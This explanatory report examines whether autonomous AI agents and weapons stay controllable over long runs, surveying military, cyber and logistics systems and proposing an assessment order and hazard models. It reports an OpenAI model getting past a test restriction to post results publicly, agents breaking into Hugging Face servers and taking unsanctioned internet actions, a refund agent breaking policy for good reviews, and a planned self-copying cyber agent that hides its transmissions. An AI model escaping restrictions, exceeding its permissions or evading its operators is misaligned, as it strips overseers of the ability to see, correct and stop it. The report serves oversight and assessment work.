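# Showing that autonomous AI systems stay controllable over long periods before they are used in logistics, infrastructure and weapons

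## What it means for an AI system to stay controllable over time

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as running software, sending messages or steering a machine. It is controllable when the people responsible for it can tell what it is doing, change its instructions, and stop it before it does irreversible harm. A system can be controllable for an afternoon but not after a month. This has become a practical concern because governments and firms are using such systems in supply chains, power and transport networks, and armed forces. Critics say they are doing so before anyone has shown that the systems stay controllable over time.

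### The argument and who makes it

The critics' case runs as follows:

1. AI systems now run unattended for long periods.
2. Organisations are placing them in roles where failures are hard to undo.
3. Nobody has shown that human control over these systems lasts as long as the systems run.
4. So adoption has run ahead of demonstration.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". The evidence comes from limited internal use under monitoring, so the runs were unattended only in the sense that no person approved each step. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, judged sustained autonomous operation infeasible because agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. OpenAI's account makes part of that judgement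 out of date, but only for one developer's internal model.

The sources disagree about how far agents have already been placed in hard-to-undo roles. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, opens by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further and describes the systems now entering military service as agents that run on large language models and plan over extended periods. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) found that the US military's AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Carnegie's report draws on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian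 armed forces and the defence industry, whereas neither of the other two papers offers an inventory of systems in use. The premise that agents are being placed in such roles is sound as a description of the trend, but weaker as a description of what agents already decide alone.

Whether anyone has shown lasting control depends on the standard of proof. The six agencies write that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter rule that where failure has irreversible consequences, nobody should deploy a model to act alone if people cannot govern it while it runs, whatever its benchmark scores. The Eurasia Review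 opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (October 2026) puts the burden on the operator to show that a system's authority remains justified and enforceable.

OpenAI, by contrast, argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. On this view, evidence of control builds up during use. That is reasonable for office software, where a rollback undoes most of the damage. It is much harder to accept for a weapon or a substation, where the first failure may cause serious harm that a rollback can't undo. The argument therefore depends on a norm that its four steps don't state, which is that whoever deploys a system in such a role must show beforehand that it can be controlled. Someone who rejects this norm can accept every factual premise and still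 see no reason to delay deployment.

Other writers share this conclusion but don't supply every step of the argument. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI companies are releasing technologies that can evade human control, but his examples are mostly tests of deception and resistance to shutdown and have little to do with duration. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published by War on the Rocks, calls on defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command, since machine speed and coordination can outpace oversight. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, reports similar statements from the heads of AI companies. Amodei of Anthropic argues that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, and Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that people might struggle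 to intervene when necessary. The worry is older than language models. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) traces a version of it to Arkin, who wrote in 2016 that autonomous AI was advancing faster than people could understand its implications or make policy for it.

### Seeing, correcting and stopping in time

The three abilities can fail separately. An operator may see a system doing the wrong thing but have no means to redirect it, or may have a working off switch but not realise it is time to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on control theory and cybernetics to set out four conditions for being in control. Someone must be able to set and reset goals; a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work; the loop must have enough capacity, including reaction time, for the disturbances it meets; and the goals of the parts must agree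 sufficiently with the goals of the whole. Seeing, correcting and stopping in time correspond to the first three conditions. Leaving out the fourth lets an assessor test control without first establishing the system's goals.

The Eurasia Review article gives a hypothetical case from military logistics. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service until the deadline for safe cancellation has passed. Despite the confirmation, the operator can no longer follow the operation or halt it. This can be called a failure without knowing whether the machine "intended" anything.

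Loss of control therefore occurs when at least one of the three abilities fails while the system is running, whether or not harm follows. Many authors define it more narrowly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that several require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. They instead propose three degrees: a deviation that people contain fairly easily, a bounded loss that they contain only with great difficulty, and a strict loss that is permanent and ends in human extinction.

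Whether any loss of control has happened yet depends on how the term is defined. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology, which employs all three, states that hard evidence of AI's potential for it does not yet exist. If loss of control is instead defined as an event, a case that OpenAI has reported already qualifies. One of the company's models got past a restriction on its test environment and posted results on a public site. Staff closed the posting quickly, but too late to undo the publication, because other people had already seen the method and used it. The harm was slight.

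An unauthorised action does not by itself show that control has been lost. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, and that staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff could still stop the agents, but it is less clear whether they could see what the agents were doing before the detection, and an assessor would want the logs for that period.

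Some specialists dispute talk of lost control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the security of the test environment was "extremely lax". Aleksandar Valjarevic, who heads a security company, similarly says in Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) that such things should not happen where organisations apply basic controls. Both may well be right about the cause, but the definition does not depend on the cause, since an agent that follows its training past weak security has still gone where nobody meant it to go. Their objection matters more for the remedy, because if ordinary security is enough, an operator should find it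 comparatively easy to demonstrate control.

### Reliable and aligned are different properties

A system can be reliable, meaning that it does its task, or aligned, meaning that it pursues the outcomes its users want, without being controllable. People often mistakenly infer controllability from one or the other.

Communications of the ACM describes Israel's Harop drone as able to loiter over a battlefield and attack targets it detects even when the soldiers who launched it are long gone. If a drone used this way found its target every time, it would be reliable, but nobody would be there to correct it, and it could not judge what a commander would want if the situation had changed.

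An AI system can be controllable even when it breaks the rules it was given. IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun to approve refunds outside company policy because those decisions brought good reviews, according to *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV that relays CNBC. The agent would still be fully controllable if its supervisors could read every decision, rewrite its instructions and hold payments before the money left.

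An AI system can be aligned without being controllable. For example, an agent that coordinates repairs after a storm might aim at exactly what the grid operator's engineers want but misread the damage reports. If the storm has also cut the engineers' link to the agent, they can't correct it.

Because of the last case, progress on alignment would not settle whether a system stays controllable. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, malfunctions unrelated to a system's aims might still occur, since they are difficult to rule out in advance.

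### Run length, service life and late failure

Whether an AI system stays controllable over time depends partly on its run length and its service life. Run length is the time the system works without a reset or new human direction. Service life is the total time one version stays in use, across all its runs. An agent that operators restart every night for two years has a run length of at most 24 hours and a service life of two years, or about 730 runs. An agent that works for two weeks without a reset has a run length of 336 hours and may never start a second run. The nightly restarts protect the first agent from problems that build up within a run, but not from changes in the world over the two years.

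A thousand one-hour tests provide as much evidence as a single 1,000-hour run only if the chance of failure per hour stays constant throughout the run. There are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Language model agents work from a growing record of instructions, tool results and their own notes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training aimed at this weakness kept a model aligned for longer. Persistence also makes failures more likely on long runs. The model that posted its results in public had worked for about an hour before it found a way past the restriction, so a thirty-minute test would have missed this.

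The consequences of an agent's actions also accumulate. Sahoo proposes scoring each action between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to reverse, adding up the scores during the run, and making the agent pause for human approval when the total reaches a budget the commander has set. His worked example uses a budget of 5.0 per drone. If every action scored 0.05, the agent would pause at the hundredth action, while a test of twenty actions would reach only 1.0 and look harmless.

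A system's surroundings can change while the system stays the same. In another case from the Romanian report, a drinks manufacturer introduced holiday labels that its AI system did not recognise. The system treated them as an error signal and kept ordering new production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. A test with the old labels could not have revealed this problem.

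Instructions and permissions also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner reviews its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow then gains the agent's access to contracts and payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the attacker is acting under the agent's identity.

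The people overseeing a system also change over time, perhaps most of all. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots and vehicles in critical infrastructure, notes that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators. Sahoo adds that during long operations, the operator's picture of an agent drifts away from its actual state, so corrections stop making sense. A sudden return of control can also go badly. In the crash of Air France 447, which Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) recounts, a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to switch off and hand the aircraft back to its crew, and all 228 people on board died. Gradual decline is harder to notice. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on her report, Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as happening incrementally while a system appears normal most of the time.

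### Narrow autonomy and general agents

Narrow autonomous systems, such as robotaxis, missile-defence guns and warehouse robots, each do one kind of work with a limited set of actions. A general agent combines a language model with tools, memory and planning, accepts loosely specified goals, and in some designs creates further agents to help. People debating control often fail to distinguish the two, and so treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

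Sahoo distinguishes most sharply between traditional automation and general AI agents. He notes that a drone following waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. A general agent can interpret an order differently from the person who gave it, accept a correction but replan around it, or stick to its own assessment when the operator disagrees. It can also lose touch with its operator over a long mission, take many small steps that together become irreversible, and trigger defensive reactions among other agents. Sahoo says traditional automation has a partial counterpart to losing touch with the operator and a limited one to the accumulation of small steps. He derives these failures from what agents can do and illustrates them with an invented mission, so the list shows assessors what to look for but not how often it occurs.

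Narrow systems also differ in how predictable they are and whether people can correct them during use. The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems run on fixed if-then rules, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output. Both have still been involved in tragic accidents. A robotaxi is just as narrow in purpose but relies on trained software, whose behaviour is not reliably predictable outside its training conditions. Some weapons, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), switch to autonomy only when jamming or distance breaks the link to the operator. Nobody can correct such a weapon after the link breaks, so control has to come from limits that people set before launch.

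| Claim | Narrow autonomy | General agents |
|---|---|---|
| They run unattended for long periods | True; versions of autonomous weapons have existed for decades | True of some recent systems, for hours to weeks |
| They work where failures are hard to undo | True of weapons and vehicles | Increasingly true, though US military AI is still mostly narrow |
| Nobody has shown lasting control | Depends on the design; fixed rules are easier to check than trained software | Best supported here, given the state of evaluation methods |
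| They may forget or reinterpret instructions | Does not apply to fixed-rule systems | Applies |
| Surroundings change and operators stop watching | Applies | Applies |

### The order of work for an assessor

Anyone judging a particular system should start with the role it will fill and then consider the evidence in a fixed order. For instance, hours of operation without a reported failure mean little unless someone has checked that operators would have noticed one.

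1. Check what is in service: the version, its tasks and permissions, and how long it runs without a reset.
2. Measure its behaviour over runs as long as the intended ones.
3. Test whether people can notice, correct and stop it in time, including any work it has delegated.
4. Count the hours without a loss of control and compare them with what the role demands.
5. See which limits on its behaviour engineers can prove, and under what assumptions.
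6. Submit the whole case to an approver who is independent of the developer and the operator.
7. Decide whether to approve the role, narrow it or refuse it, and name the changes, such as a new model, tool or permission, that reopen the decision.

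## Checking what already runs unattended in logistics, infrastructure and weapons

Only fielded systems, which people rely on for ordinary work, can show that organisations have already adopted autonomous AI before demonstrating that it stays controllable over long periods. Tested systems have run in trials. Announced systems, which an organisation intends to build or buy, show where adoption is heading.

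By this measure, the premise is partly true. Narrow autonomous systems operate in freight and in war without a person approving each move. General agents do real work on at least one military network, where people still check them every day. The systems that would give people the least control are mostly still plans and prototypes.

### What the Pentagon has on its books

The US Department of Defense had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on October 14, 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials thought the true number was probably higher (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). A use case is any specific scenario in which the department uses AI, so the total doesn't show how many systems act alone.

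GAO examined ten cases, one from each of ten parts of the department. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, describes several of them:

- The Army wants sensors on its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that find and follow enemy drones, so that soldiers can react sooner.
- The Navy and its partners are adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels.
- Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, which would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously.
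- Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a set of agents that brings data from many sources into one interface.
- The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help small units make decisions in heavy fighting when they have lost contact with their commanders.

Most of these projects find or sort things for people, who then decide what to do. Maven, the department's best-known AI project, does the same with objects in imagery and video. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's finding that US military AI is still mostly narrow tools that help people do their work. CHAOS comes closest to acting on its own. The Marine Corps project raises a different concern. Marines can ignore the agents' advice, but a unit cut off from its headquarters has nobody to check it with.

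GAO also surveyed the ten offices about oversight. Seven expected someone to monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment. The other three did not know, which matters most for control because their systems may run with nobody watching. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not. The four are arguably more worrying than the six, since an office that has found no risks in an AI system may not have looked very hard.

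Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six tenets for responsible AI, one of which calls for real-time monitoring. The tenets aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR they were "a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for applying them were unfinished in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

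GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common the problems are across the department. It ran the survey between June and August 2025, when some projects were at an early stage, so an answer of "don't know" may have meant that nobody had decided yet. The answers also predate the agents that the Army began building in April 2026.

Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* summarises an earlier GAO review of 13 AI purchases by the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies. The review found that agencies struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation because AI systems vary so much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a model's outputs with state partners because it had not secured the data rights when it signed the contract. The same mistake with an autonomous vehicle could leave the operator unable to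 give the vehicle's logs to an independent assessor. Buyers of such systems should therefore settle access to the logs in the contract.

### Vehicles that drive themselves and wait to fire

A trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in mid-October 2026 shows how the US military currently divides work between machine and operator. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose account is relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, sent out four ground vehicles as part of RACER, its off-road autonomy programme. An operator received satellite imagery and a tip about a simulated threat, and sent the vehicles to the area. One drove ahead to scout, and the other three waited before moving up to give cover. After simulated rocket fire at a target about 300 yards away, the last vehicle came over a ridge to survey the result.

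Jason Gregory, a technical advisor at DARPA, said that all the movement and detection was autonomous, but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The operator therefore controlled firing directly, but had less direct control over everything else, since the vehicles chose their own paths and selected what to show the operator. If a detection is wrong, a person who relies on it to approve a shot will be wrong too. Tom's Hardware gives no figures for how long the vehicles ran or how often the operator had to step in, and does not say whether anyone ordered them to stop in the middle of a manoeuvre, all of which an assessor would want to know.

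The testers consider the vehicles ready for other missions, including carrying food and ammunition. But a supply run involves no trigger, so it would lack the safeguard that made the Fort Knox trial reassuring unless the designers added an equivalent, such as requiring a person to approve each change of route. DARPA plans further tests with serving soldiers in December, which would be a good chance to learn how people manage the vehicles when they are tired or busy.

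Drones in Ukraine need autonomy in large part because of jamming. A common arrangement, described in *Stop Saying "AI"*, is for the drone to switch to autonomy when it loses its link. In an attack, the drone may then fly unattended for only seconds or minutes, after the pilot has chosen the target.

The US Navy has gone further in one case but disclosed little about it. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that on October 14, 2026, the Navy's acting secretary announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy has named neither the vessel nor its payload. Outsiders can't tell whether it carries weapons, how much of its work is autonomous, or who can stop it if the carrier loses contact. Official reviews can be just as hard to see. Ceder's *US Navy must improve process for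 developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports that GAO finished a classified report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 but did not release an unclassified version until June 2026.

### Project Agincourt and the Army's 2028 deadline

The US Autonomous Warfare Command is so far only a proposal, though it is sometimes cited as proof that autonomous weapons are already in general use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, together with Project Agincourt, an interim effort to prepare for it (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services.

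Hegseth's memorandum sets a target date of October 1, 2027 for the new command. The National Law Review explains that the president can create such a command under existing law, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth described may require legislation. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. For now, the Pentagon has only a small office that coordinates investment in uncrewed systems and is working out a new way to buy them.

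The Army's plans are more specific. On October 1, 2026, its acting secretary, Adam Telle, directed the service to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, which begins one year after his order and ends two years after it. These include fires (weapons such as artillery and rockets), combat vehicles, resupply watercraft, reconnaissance systems, and machines that breach obstacles. The list doesn't specify how much the systems will decide for themselves, which affects what evidence of control they need. An "autonomous" combat vehicle could drive itself and leave every shot to a person, as at Fort Knox, or it could select targets within limits that a commander sets beforehand, which would require quite different evidence.

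The schedule also limits what the Army can learn before it fields anything. It can run many copies of a vehicle at once to collect more hours, but it can't speed up the changes that come with a long service life, such as new enemy tactics, worn sensors, or crews that have stopped paying attention. Learning is harder still because Hegseth, citing Ukraine, also wants the Army to adapt its systems quickly as the battlefield changes. If engineers keep modifying a vehicle's software, each version has a short service life, and hours from the old version count towards the new one only if someone can show that the changes did not affect control.

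Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote on October 19 that "evidence will decide outcomes," in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They added that competitions, exercises and performance in combat will determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. That is a sensible way to find out whether a weapon works, but it doesn't test whether people can correct or stop it. If nobody sends a recall order during the exercises, a drone swarm could win all of them without anyone learning that it ignores such orders.

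Combat is also a risky place for a system's first long run with an unreliable link, because a failure there can't be undone. Exercises can reveal a loss of control while the ammunition is simulated. West and Strasiser would probably answer, correctly, that no exercise fully reproduces war, but this is a reason to test recall and shutdown as hard as possible in exercises first. Their letter gives no date for the start of operational testing, so there is still time to make those tests a condition of fielding.

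### Agents on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's part of the US military's information network, which carries communications and supports the movement of forces. Its agents are among the best-documented general agents working in real infrastructure. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to train agents for staff jobs such as data engineer or host analyst. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* describes how the command first ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then gradually let them onto the live network. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that they were already helping to hunt for intruders and manage security risk.

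Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said on October 12 that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". He also said that every machine team checks in with its human team daily, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). These are different safeguards. A person in the loop usually approves an action before it takes effect, while a daily check may find a mistake many hours afterwards. A daily check is probably enough for an agent that reads logs and writes up what it finds, but it would be a weak safeguard for one that can disconnect machines or change who has access to them.

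Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the tight limits on what they may do. The claim is plausible, but an assessor can't use it without knowing how many agents there were, how many hours they worked and what counts as straying. With that information, the assessor could turn it into a count of failure-free hours.

The command treats each agent like a new recruit. An agent must pass a job qualification before it receives missions, and staff retrain it when it makes mistakes. This gives the command a clear procedure and a record of who approved what. But a qualification test for people assumes they already have common sense. Discussing a different Army programme, William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, said the military trusts a 19-year-old corporal with live rounds partly because the corporal knows enough about the world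 to sense when not to act. He said current public AI lacks that knowledge. An agent could therefore pass the same test as a human analyst and still do something no analyst would consider.

The command intends to loosen the limits step by step. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an earlier roadmap under which the command was to progress from assisted operations to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. The more immediate step is Project Griffin, for which the Army planned to award two contracts in October 2026. The Army wants agents that respond to attacks on its networks, so that a human operator doesn't have to reach a keyboard instantly. Eubank asked, "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" The Army has not yet decided which responses the agents may carry out alone.

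Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. If that figure is the share of attacks detected, it doesn't show how often the platform raises a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some time when a person reads each alert, but it could cut a working unit off from the network if an agent acts on it. The Army therefore needs the false-alarm rate before it can judge how much authority Griffin's agents should have.

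### A cyber weapon that would avoid contact with its operators

The Army's plans for attack are bolder. In October 2026, The Intercept published details of ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to develop AI agents that break into an adversary's networks and disable targets there. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises the documents, which the Army had circulated to possible contractors. In one scenario, an agent starts from a single laptop, finds other targets on the same network on its own, and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The copies erase themselves when the work is done.

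The project page specifies that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Several of the other requirements would weaken control even if the agents did exactly what the Army wanted:

- The agents report back as little as possible and hide any transmissions they do make, so operators would often not know what they were doing.
- An order to change course would have to reach an agent that avoids communicating, possibly on a network with no outside connection.
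- Stopping one copy would leave the others running, and operators may not know how many exist.
- Self-erasure removes evidence that investigators would need if something went wrong.

The main safeguard in the documents is a set of triggers that operators define in advance to determine what the agents attack and where. Commanders place similar limits on a weapon that will lose its radio link, but the comparison offers little reassurance because a program that copies itself lacks the physical limits that range and fuel put on a missile's mistakes. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had staged its operations there, and disable it on the way. Losing control of an agent could therefore harm a utility that has never adopted AI.

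No one outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes it as being in early prototyping and industry assessment, with an assessment event held from October 6 to 8. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage. ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore good evidence of what the Army wants but no evidence of what it has fielded. Eubank's assurance that a person is in the loop for all current work does not necessarily contradict the documents, which describe a future tool, but it should not be extended to that tool.

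Agent Network, a less secretive project, could put AI agents closer to decisions about lethal force. It is one of seven flagship projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and aims to place agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). It covers work from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. If agents take over several of those steps, a commander who still approves the final strike may be approving the result of a long run that nobody watched.

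### Freight, warehouses and utilities

Civil logistics has the strongest claim to unattended operation today. Aurora, an American company, began hauling commercial freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Soon afterwards it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, while maintaining that the software needed no help. An assessor should therefore ask what "driverless" means at the time being assessed. A self-driving truck is a narrow system that makes trips of a few hours. It can usually pull over when something goes wrong, which makes it easier to show that it stays controllable, though its record must still be good enough for a vehicle of its weight at motorway speed.

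Warehouse robots have an even simpler fallback, because they work in a closed area and generally stand still when halted. Stopping supply-chain software, however, doesn't cancel the orders it has already placed, so the drinks manufacturer from the Romanian report would still have had its surplus cans after switching the system off. In military resupply, a boat that stops may be safe itself but leave a unit without ammunition, so stopping is not always the safe option.

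Grids, water plants and factories have relied on automation for decades. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve, but it follows a fixed rule that engineers can inspect and test. Giving trained models or language-model agents authority over such equipment is the difficult step. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to rely on language models for those decisions, and to ensure the plant can continue or shut down safely if the AI fails.

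That advice is close to the definition of a controllable system, but it describes what operators should do. There is little evidence that general agents already hold such authority, and the 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives no examples. This is not enough to conclude either that such agents are widespread or that there are none, so an assessor should ask each utility what its software may switch, open or close without approval.

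### Twelve systems compared

"Unknown" in the table means that the public accounts discussed above don't settle the point. It doesn't mean that the operator lacks the information.

| System | Kind | Status | Run length | What a person must approve | Public evidence about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's freight trucks | Narrow | Fielded in 2025 | A few hours per trip | Route and conditions, before the trip | The company's own safety claims |
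| Army resupply watercraft | Probably narrow | Announced for fiscal 2028 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RACER ground vehicles | Narrow | Tested | Unknown | Every shot | Account of one demonstration |
| Army autonomous fires and combat vehicles | Probably narrow | Announced for fiscal 2028 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| XM30 drone-detection sensors | Narrow | In development | Unknown | The response, on the published description | Unknown |
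| Vessel with the *Theodore Roosevelt* group | Secret | Deployed | Secret | Secret | None; vessel and payload are secret |
| Ukrainian drones that take over when the link fails | Narrow | Fielded | Seconds to minutes after the link fails | The target, before the link fails | Unknown |
| Marine Corps decision agents | General | Tested | Unknown | The decision itself | Unknown |
| Army Cyber Command's network agents | General, in limited roles | In use under supervision | Unknown; people check daily | All work, according to the commander | His statement that none has strayed |
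| Project Griffin | Probably general | Contract stage | Unknown | Undecided | None yet |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Probably general | Early prototyping | Unknown | Triggers, before launch | None |
| OpenAI's long-horizon models | General | Limited internal use | Hours to weeks | No approval of each step; staff monitor runs | The developer's account, including failures |

### Where the long runs are

Software agents appear to run the longest of the general agents, and OpenAI describes work that may last days or weeks. Most weapons that act without a person do so only briefly. A drone that has lost its link acts alone for minutes at most, and a loitering weapon such as the Harop for hours. Air-defence systems can stay switched on for long periods, but each engagement is short and a crew is normally present to turn the system off.

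The exceptions are at sea. A naval mine can wait unattended for months, but its rules are so simple that goal drift is not a concern. Ocean-going uncrewed vessels are a harder case. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, has pointed to the difficulty of using uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. That crossing takes about three weeks at 10 knots and more than ten days at 20 knots. A vessel that made the trip without new human direction would match the longest runs that OpenAI describes. If it carried weapons, it could also do irreversible harm.

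The critics' argument depends on that combination, and few fielded systems clearly have it. The general agents with the longest reported runs work inside an AI company, where staff can often undo the damage. Fielded weapons can do far worse harm, but most are narrow and act alone for short periods. Operators can still lose control in a short run, for example when a drone's link breaks, but short runs remove some of the reasons to expect control to decay.

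The case that autonomous systems are being adopted before they are shown to be controllable is therefore strongest for systems that already act where operators cannot correct them, such as jammed drones, and for agents on military networks if their permissions grow faster than the published evidence. There is little support for the claim that general agents already run weapons or power grids for weeks at a time. The Army's 2028 deadline, armed vessels on long crossings and ECHOTRIBBLE could change that within a few years. The organisations responsible for these systems can still collect evidence before deploying them.

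## Measuring whether behaviour changes as a run gets longer

A system that will run for two weeks needs a test that can reveal a problem that first appears on the tenth day. Most published tests of AI agents are much shorter, so anyone using them to judge a long run has to extrapolate. How well that works depends on whether the chance of failure stays the same, falls or rises as the run goes on.

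### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of failure per hour for a system that has not failed so far. When the subject is control, a failure means any loss of control. Adding up the hazard over a run of t hours gives the cumulative hazard H(t). Survival, the chance of getting through the whole run without a failure, is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), with H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du,

where h(u) is the hazard rate at hour u. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.001 per hour, H for a two-week run is 336 × 0.001 = 0.336, and survival is about 71%. A system that loses control only once in a thousand hours on average would therefore do so in more than a quarter of its two-week runs.

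Statisticians often describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k). The number s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard falls during the run if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three imaginary systems, each with a 2.4% chance of failing on the first day.

| Hazard during the run | k | Survival after 1 day | Survival after 14 days | Survival after 30 days |
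|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 97.6% | 89% | 83% |
| Constant | 1 | 97.6% | 71% | 49% |
| Rising | 1.5 | 97.6% | 28% | 2% |

An assessor who counted only first-day failures would rate all three equally. Restarting every night helps if the hazard rises during a run and a restart clears whatever has built up, because the system then stays in its safest hours. If the hazard falls instead, nightly restarts keep returning the system to its most dangerous hours.

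### Ord's half-life model

Much of the data on how agents' success changes with task length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mainly on software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

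The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. A long task has many steps, any of which can end the attempt, so success halves with every fixed increase in length, much as a radioactive sample decays. On this model the time horizon at success rate p is

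T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is then 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 as long.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's task suite can measure reliably, the formula predicts about 5.2 hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, reached only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, according to Blockchain News. If its true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the prediction is even further off.

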